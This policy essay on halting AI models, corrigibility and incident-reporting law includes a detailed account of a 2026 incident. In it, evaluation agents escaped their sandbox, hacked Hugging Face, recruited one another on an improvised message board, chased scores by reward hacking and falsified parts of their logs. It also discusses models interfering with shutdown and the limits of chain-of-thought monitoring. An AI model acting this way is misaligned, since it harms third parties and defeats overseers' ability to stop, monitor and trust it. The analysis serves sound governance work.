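Stock exchanges have used automatic trading halts for decades. In the United States, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified, and traders know the rule in advance. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

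A badly chosen threshold can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule that halted trading after falls of 5% and 7%. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling.

AI has no single public number, like a share index, that falls when something is wrong. A company can still automate some responses, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest doing so where people would be too slow, for example when a model starts to output instructions for making a new pathogen or when someone is copying its weights. They also want people to be able to order a stop when no threshold has been crossed, because some dangers won't have been defined in advance.

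Restarting a model is also harder than reopening an exchange. Trading can resume after 15 minutes even if no one knows why prices fell, but a developer that restarts a model without finding the fault will probably have the same problem again.

Barnett and colleagues suggest putting circuit breakers on things AI might disrupt, such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains. This may be the most neutral form of halting. A grid that isolates a failing section limits the damage whether the cause was a fallen tree, a criminal, a faulty program or an AI system with its own aims. Nobody has to locate or understand the AI system first.

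### Who may order a halt?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training. The shutdown had to cover the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies controlled by others. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. SB 53, which California passed the following year, has no shutdown requirement.

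Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design each high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must halt in a safe state, which matters for machines such as surgical robots that could injure someone by freezing mid-movement. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

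US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down, suspend or shut down a model. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that developers would also have to tell the department within 15 days if anything sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction. That duty is useful whether or not AI systems have goals, since the cause could be a model with an aim, a software fault or a disloyal employee.

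*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft applies only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the government would have to convince a court.

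| Proposal | Who may block a model | On what showing |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The Secretary of Commerce | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; separate emergency orders can halt a model |
| MONITOR Act | The government, by withholding approval | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |

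Hashim and colleagues consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three congressional proposals. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency orders in the July version of the bill, which Trahan has since revised. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, after a preliminary look at the evidence. A final order would require the full written finding and last 90 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

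The July version's definition of catastrophic risk is neutral, because a regulator could apply it without deciding whether the model had goals. It covers a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model must materially contribute to the incident by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

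The burden of proof is harder to make neutral. Misuse usually leaves evidence of an "imminent" risk, such as a criminal's chat logs or an attack in progress. But people who see AI as an agent think a capable model might give no sign of danger until it was too late to stop it, so they have reason to prefer a system like MONITOR's, which keeps a model unreleased until someone has approved it. People who see AI as a tool are more likely to object that approval delays useful products and favours companies with many lawyers. American courts might also treat a ban on publishing a model as a restriction on speech, and the government would then have to justify each refusal promptly.

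Approval before release does not protect against a model that is dangerous while still inside the company. SAFE covers this better because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately.

### When the system could work against the halt

Stopping a tool requires engineering and authority. If the system is an agent, people also need it not to work against them, and everything in the table of levels becomes less reliable. An inventory of copies is incomplete if the model has started some that nobody listed. Cancelling its access keys doesn't cut off its access if it has created others, and a second copy of the same model, used as a fallback, may also work against the people trying to stop the first.

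Even an AI system without goals can be hard to stop. Data centres commonly run software that restarts any program that crashes, so a model's process may be running again seconds after someone kills it. Regular shutdown drills would reveal this kind of fault. They are less informative if the model has goals, since a model that recognised a drill could cooperate and then behave differently in a real emergency.

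Ideally, an AI system would accept correction, including being switched off. AI researchers call this *corrigibility*. Systems won't automatically have this property, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues made an early formal attempt at corrigibility by adjusting a system's goals so that it would lose nothing by being switched off. At best, this made the system indifferent to shutdown, with no reason to sabotage its off switch but also no reason to repair a broken one.

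*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would positively want to keep its off switch. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which value is correct.

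- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the action if it is good and presses the switch if it is bad.

The robot therefore prefers to defer, for the same reason that a doctor who isn't sure of a diagnosis orders a free and perfectly accurate test. If *U* is the value of the action and π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets it go ahead, the robot's incentive to defer is

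$$\Delta = \mathrm{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathrm{E}[U],\, 0)$$

which is 6 − 2 = 4 here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either way.

The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the robot's goal is already to do what is best for the person. A machine that is certain its goal is to make paperclips learns nothing useful from a person's disapproval, so it has no reason to wait for it. The game therefore shows only how a system with roughly the right goal should treat its off switch, not how to give it that goal.

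For the robot in this example to defer, the person must also be less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the person chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 from acting only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot is instead 95% sure the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it defers only if *e* is below 5%.

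Sometimes that is how people would want it to behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning is worrying when a system knows much more than its overseers, or merely thinks it does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who don't see the whole situation. This is closer to a manager supervising an AI system that has read every document in the company.

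The person's decision must also be the robot's only way to learn more. If the robot could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action was good and then decide, it would again expect 6, with no risk of the person choosing wrongly. And the game lasts for only one decision. A robot that expected to do years of valuable work would also have to count the loss of that work against being switched off.

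Designers can't solve these problems by making a system as uncertain as possible, because a system with no idea what people want is useless. A system could also learn to defer for other reasons. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the incentive to ask for permission comes from the rewards a system learns and doesn't require built-in uncertainty about what the person wants.

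It isn't clear how much of this applies to today's models, since "a calculator of expected value" is at best a loose description of a language model. In some experiments, models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Critics suggest that these models weren't trying to preserve themselves but were responding to conflicting instructions to complete the task and to allow the shutdown.

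Whichever explanation is right, a developer can keep the off switch out of the model's reach by denying it access to the systems that start and stop programs, arranging for people to cut the power by hand, and making sure those people don't rely on the same model for advice. These precautions cost little and also protect against a hacker who has taken over the model, so they are good candidates for no-regret measures.

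Shutdown measures work only while the model stays where its developer can find it. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly easy to shut down an AI system confined to data centres. They aren't sure anyone could stop one that has spread to personal computers, and the last resorts they mention include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Copies held by criminals pose much the same difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework because a developer can't enforce restrictions on them.

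### The cost of false alarms

Stopping a widely used model can do serious harm. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the AI Kill Switch Act raised concerns about business continuity, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could cause deaths.

Shutting down an AI system also becomes more disruptive over time, as more people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it posted offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it made things up. Few people had come to depend on either. A company whose model runs inside thousands of other products would hesitate much longer, particularly if its customers could switch to a less cautious competitor.

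Most alarms about rare events are false, even if the monitoring system is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous incident occurs on one day in a thousand, and that a system detects 95% of incidents but also raises an alarm on 1% of safe days. In a thousand days it would raise about 11 alarms, of which only about one (9%) would be real.

Stopping can still make sense when an alarm is probably false. If stopping costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* when the alarm is real, it is worthwhile on average whenever the probability of a real alarm exceeds *C*/*L*. If a stop costs $10 million and an incident costs $1 billion, that threshold is 1%, so the company should stop at every alarm, even though most will be false. If hospitals and banks depend on the model and a stop costs $200 million, the threshold is 20%, and the company should first do something cheaper, such as limiting requests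 while it investigates.

When false alarms are frequent, the people on duty also learn to ignore them. An attacker who can fake an alarm can take down a service that a whole country relies on without breaking into it, and a government could use emergency powers to punish a company it dislikes. The hearings and time limits in the FRONTIER Act offer some protection against political abuse, but little against a faked alarm, which does its damage in the first few hours.

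People who agree that a company should be able to stop its model may therefore disagree about when to do it. Someone who thinks ignoring a real alarm would lead to a $1 billion cyberattack at worst would not accept a $200 million shutdown for a 9% chance that the alarm is real, because the chance would have to be at least 20% to justify it. Someone who thinks the same alarm could be the only warning before people lose control of the model would put the possible loss far higher. If they put it at $100 billion, a 0.2% chance would be enough to justify the shutdown, and they would want to stop the model every time the alarm went off.

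## Can incident reporting avoid taking sides on machine agency?

Incident reporting is supposed to help a company decide whether an alarm justifies a shutdown by letting it learn how similar alarms turned out elsewhere. It looks like the most neutral of the six measures, because people can describe what a system did and fix the weakness it exposed without first agreeing on why the system did it.

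*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a good example. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Someone who sees AI as an agent will notice that the model found new means when the old ones failed, while someone who sees it as a tool will notice that the test had access to live websites. Either way, other developers who run similar tests would want to know about the incident, and their first step would be to cut off that access.

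### How aviation does it

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Investigators later disagreed about whether the TWA crew or the air traffic controllers were at fault, but a warning would have helped TWA's pilots in either case.

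The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it therefore asked the space agency NASA, which can't punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
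2. Analysts with aviation experience read it, and may call the reporter to ask for details.
3. They remove names and anything else that could identify the reporter.
4. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and adds many of the anonymous reports to a public database.

In return, the FAA normally doesn't fine or suspend someone who reported an unintentional violation within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents separately to government investigators.

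The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, credits much of aviation's safety record to its practice of analysing and archiving failures, though better aircraft and training surely helped too. A similar system would be harder to run for AI. Pilots have a strong personal interest in preventing crashes, and people in another cockpit or the control tower may also notice a near miss. If an AI model misbehaves during a test, the only witnesses may be a few employees of one company, and the only record may be a log that the model could have altered.

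### What the laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list but a shorter deadline. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

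The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is a non-binding set of 29 criteria for describing incidents consistently across countries.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
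|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; "loss of control" that causes death or injury; a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer's controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
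| RAISE Act (New York) | The same four | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay under the Act; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for the rest | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
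| Common reporting framework (OECD) | Harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment; also hazards that could plausibly lead to such harm | None | None; governments can build it into their own systems |

Most of these triggers are outcomes that a regulator can establish without asking whether a model wanted anything, such as a death, a power station stopping or a copy of the weights leaving the developer's systems. The European code counts the loss of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach whether a thief took them or the model copied them out itself.

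Reporting rules triggered by outcomes are neutral on machine agency, but they can take effect too late. Under SB 53, a thief could copy a leading model's weights and sell them to a hostile government, and the developer would not have to report the theft as such until someone was hurt. An earlier draft was broader, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

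### "Loss of control" and "deceptive techniques"

Two phrases in the American laws seem to imply more about the model. "Loss of control" is the easier one to read neutrally, since a driver can lose control of a car without the car having goals. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, but a regulator could ask what the developer had permitted the model to do, whether the model went beyond that, and whether anyone with authority could have stopped it in time. The regulator could answer all three questions using permissions, logs and records of attempted shutdowns, but would also have to show that the loss of control caused a death or injury.

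The trigger for deception is harder to apply, and it's the only one of the four that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. A regulator would have to establish that:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer,
- it did so "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring,
- this did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and
- it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

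Suppose an AI agent deletes files it had no permission to touch, and its log records no deletions. It might have made an error, since language models often report their work inaccurately. It might have learned in training that clean logs earn higher scores. Or it might have wanted to avoid discovery.

A behavioural test can separate the error from the other two. The developer could recreate the situation several hundred times, with and without a forbidden deletion to report. If the agent writes a false log in about 2% of runs either way, it is probably just careless. If it writes one in 2% of runs without a deletion but 40% of runs with one, the false logs work as concealment, whether or not the agent intends to deceive, just as a moth's camouflage deceives birds without the moth intending it.

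Under this reading, the regulator doesn't have to decide whether the model has beliefs and desires. Nor does it have to decide whether the model has a stable goal of its own, because a habit learned in training would produce the same figures. But the regulator still has to attribute some goal-directedness to the model, because the word "to" in the statute requires it to say that the false logs served a purpose in that situation. People who see AI as a tool can usually accept this much, as they can accept that a chess program sacrifices a queen to win.

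They are more likely to disagree about the risk of catastrophe. On the agentic picture, a model that hides a forbidden deletion may well hide something worse later, so the false log is evidence of serious danger. On the non-agentic picture, the false log may be a quirk of one badly designed task. No experiment on that task alone can settle which picture is right, so whoever applies this part of the definition has to make a forecast that depends partly on which picture they hold. The developer makes the first forecast when it decides whether to file a report.

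Lawmakers could remove that part and require developers to report any confirmed concealment that occurs outside a test for concealment. The definition would then be close to neutral on machine agency, but developers would have to file many more reports about trivial cases.

### Near misses

None of the four triggers seems to cover the visa applications. Nobody was hurt, and Hoefer mentions no deception. Anthropic reported the episode to the government anyway. State officials said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

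Federal law doesn't fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if no data leaks and no customer is injured. In October 2026, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned a defence official to design the process.

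*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes defining an incident by its effects, as an event that caused harm or could have caused harm but didn't. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, also recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models.

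People would still disagree about which incidents "could have" caused a catastrophe. Aviation investigators can measure how close two planes came, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a model came to causing a catastrophe, so people with opposing views of machine agency will give very different estimates. It would work better to require developers to report a list of observable events, such as a model entering an outside system without permission, continuing to run after an order to stop, altering its own logs, or copying any model's weights to an unapproved place. Both sides could apply this list in the same way, even if they thought some of the items were unimportant.

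A longer list would produce many more reports. Aviation's system receives roughly 100,000 a year, and its analysts have to choose which to study closely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incoming reports among California's important early choices.

GovAI's brief also proposes requiring developers to preserve specified data and making it easier to tell which AI agent did what. Both proposals are more urgent if AI systems are agents, because a model that conceals its actions can mislead investigators if it can edit the logs they rely on. Storing the logs where no model can change them solves part of that problem, and it also helps to catch a dishonest employee.

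### What the record leaves out

Until governments publish their own data, people who want to know how AI fails have to rely mostly on public collections of incidents and on what companies choose to disclose. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the AI Incident Database valuable but point out that its cases come from news reports, which reflect the "selective and biased process" by which incidents become news.

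That bias can distort the dispute about agency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 incidents in a year look like a machine rebelling and 10,000 are ordinary software faults, such as wrongly refused benefits. If journalists cover 20% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, the database will contain 20 apparent rebellions and 50 faults. Apparent rebellions will then make up 29% of the database, but only about 1% of all incidents.

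News reports also miss what happens inside AI companies. This creates the opposite bias, against the agentic picture, because if that picture is right, some of the most important warnings will appear there first. GovAI's brief notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems AI agents had breached, and disclosures by AI companies. Public cases are therefore an unrepresentative sample for deciding which picture is right.

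The new laws haven't corrected this yet. California's reporting portal accepts confidential reports from developers and the public, but the Cal OES page describing it, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, doesn't say how many have arrived. The state's first annual summary is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028, and both will contain only anonymous totals. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reports.

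A low total of reported incidents could mean that few happened, that few met the definition, or that companies left some unreported. SB 53 also requires reports only about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and encourages them for smaller ones.

Developers' reports will include even less about open models, which anyone can run without the developer's knowledge. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that these models and the agents people build on them urgently need independent reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. An independent channel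 for users and victims would be particularly useful if AI systems are not agents, because it would also record the dull faults that journalists ignore.

### Why a company might keep quiet

An incident report can also amount to an admission of fault and lead to a lawsuit, an investigation or a fall in the share price, so companies have a reason to interpret the definitions of an incident narrowly. California keeps the reports out of public records, but the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other state agencies, and the attorney general can sue a large developer that broke the law. Aviation avoided this arrangement by sending reports to NASA rather than to the regulator.

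The penalties are small by comparison. SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, and only for developers with revenue of more than $500 million. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an incident would cost a company $10 million on average in lawsuits if it became known. Reporting it costs $10 million. Keeping quiet costs $11 million, including the fine, but only if someone finds out. If *q* is the probability of discovery, silence is cheaper whenever

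$$11q < 10$$

which is true for any *q* below about 91%. A company that cared only about money would therefore report only if it was almost certain that the incident would come out.

Lawmakers can change this calculation by making reports less costly or silence riskier. A *safe harbour* does the first by protecting a company from some of the legal consequences of reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, and GovAI's brief recommends pilot schemes. If a safe harbour halved the cost of lawsuits after a report, to $5 million, silence would be cheaper only when the chance of discovery was below 45%.

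A careless company could use incident reporting to escape responsibility. Under American aviation law, nobody may use the official investigators' accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can still sue and prove what happened by other means. An AI law could adopt a similar compromise, keeping incident reports out of such lawsuits while leaving companies liable for their conduct. If it also followed aviation in excluding deliberate violations from protection, courts would have to examine the company's intentions, but not the model's.

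The case for safe harbours is still stronger on the agentic picture. If harm comes mainly from designers and institutions, the threat of lawsuits is itself an important safety measure, and weakening it gives up some protection. If the main danger is a permanent loss of control, nobody may be able to sue afterwards, so an early warning is worth much more than the right to compensation. People in both camps can support a safe harbour, but those who hold the agentic picture should be willing to make it more generous.

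Whistleblower protection makes dangers and violations more likely to be discovered. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

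These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who sees an agent falsify its logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and the company's silence about the logs may not be illegal if it had no duty to report them. New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

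The recommendations that the Governor of California published in November 2026 would also expand incident reporting. A broader definition of an incident would help whistleblowers, because it would make it illegal to hide some kinds of incident that can legally be hidden now.

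## What did the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident show?

Several of these measures were tested in practice in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see the models' full abilities. The models left the isolated environment they were supposed to work in and reached Hugging Face's systems over the internet.

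The incident involved two models, each used to run many separate agents with their own tasks. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a version with safeguards.

### The timeline

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
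|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that they had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
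| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing who was behind it | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Another alarm went off | Began stopping ExploitGym, linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July |
| 23 July | | Reported all work with the research model's family shut down, and locked away the weights |
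| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff found one more version still running | Shut it down |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had worked out the expected answers to their tasks within hours. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answers, and they attacked Hugging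 Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

### Rogue agents or careless managers?

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describe the 64 days from 26 May to 29 July as a series of operational failures. They argue that the only intent behind a model's output is that of the people who set its goals and safeguards. In their view, investigators who start by asking why the models misbehaved therefore help the company present the breach as new and unforeseeable. In their report for Princeton University, they propose the term *AI model hazards* for what they see as conventional safeguard failures, for which regulators can hold a company accountable.

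Staff saw serious warning signs three times before the breach, but the tests continued. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about an improvised message board that the 27 June responders had known about. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

Other experts argued about whether the agents had done what OpenAI told them. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

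Later evidence favours Hobbhahn. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating. Wijk and colleagues later found that each agent had instructions to use one particular flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail. Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning before carrying on.

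In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that any single security barrier can fail, so a company needs several independent ones. On alignment, it identifies four patterns: *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), persistence with tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Some of this evidence supports the agentic picture. The models had behaved similarly in training on quite different tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet or recreating a piece of software. When the permitted tools didn't work, they looked for forbidden ones, and they did so more often as training went on, because this sometimes earned a reward. In these cases they pursued a passing grade, although OpenAI wanted them to do the work. Some agents even risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

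But the setting also mattered a great deal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. That is roughly what Archer and Suhendra's "plot extender" view would predict. Some agents running on the same models as the attackers read the message board and refused to take part.

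The evidence therefore fits something between the two pictures. The models tended to chase scores across tasks, but this tendency depended heavily on their instructions and tools, so it falls short of a stable goal that a model pursues in every setting.

Nguyen and colleagues are right that OpenAI is responsible, but the agents' behaviour still matters. An investigator who knows only that managers were careless will recommend stronger barriers, but may not ask whether agents can recruit one another or falsify their records.

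Their complaint does apply to the public evidence. As Mission Local points out, the outside investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. So independent researchers have described what the agents did, but most of what the public knows about the managers comes from OpenAI.

### How the cheating spread

The attack on Hugging Face grew as agents got one another to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during its main phase took part. One agent had stopped because it thought attacking Hugging Face would be wrong, but it resumed after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

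Both pictures can explain this. On the agentic picture, agents with similar aims recognise that they can do more together. On the non-agentic picture, language models continue the text in front of them, and a message board full of posts about cheating is a strong prompt to cheat. Either way, a developer should keep agents apart unless they need to work together.

Low rates of bad behaviour are also less reassuring when cheating can spread between agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 20,000 agents and each has a one in 1,000 chance of starting a conspiracy. At least one conspiracy is then practically certain. If better instructions reduce each agent's chance to one in 100,000, each batch of 20,000 agents still has an 18% chance of at least one conspiracy, and a single agent may be enough to draw in hundreds of others.

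### Isolation, monitoring and halting

Isolation is the remedy that depends least on whether AI systems have goals. OpenAI now runs risky tests inside several independent barriers and blocks their access to the internet, which would contain a faulty program as well as a model with its own aims. If AI systems do have goals, the barriers would also have to improve as models get better at finding flaws in them.

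In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general went further and told OpenAI to stop similar hacking tests until it could show that it ran them in "a controlled and responsible way" (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). This is reasonable as a temporary condition, whether or not AI systems have goals. But a permanent ban would leave OpenAI and everyone else knowing less about what its models can do. It also wouldn't have prevented the first message board, which agents set up in May while training on ordinary tasks.

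*Monitoring* would probably have helped too. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The agents would have been easy to monitor because they wrote openly about cheating and did little to disguise their reasoning.

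The agents were much more likely to consider disguising their actions. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied considered altering the record of what they had done, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. But the outside investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report unless the monitors use a different record.

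A developer should monitor its models whether or not they have goals, but people will disagree about how far to trust the results. Someone who sees the model as a tool will treat its chain of thought as a useful but imperfect log, while someone who sees it as an agent will worry that a later model could keep its plans out of the log.

They will also care which system does the monitoring. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies from these agents but say they can't rule them out.

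The case for *faster halting* is also strong under both pictures. On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the alarm to begin stopping ExploitGym, then another ten days to find the last running version of the research model. It evidently lacked a complete inventory of what was running. The attack had lost most of its force on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stopped. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI was trying to stop the attack.

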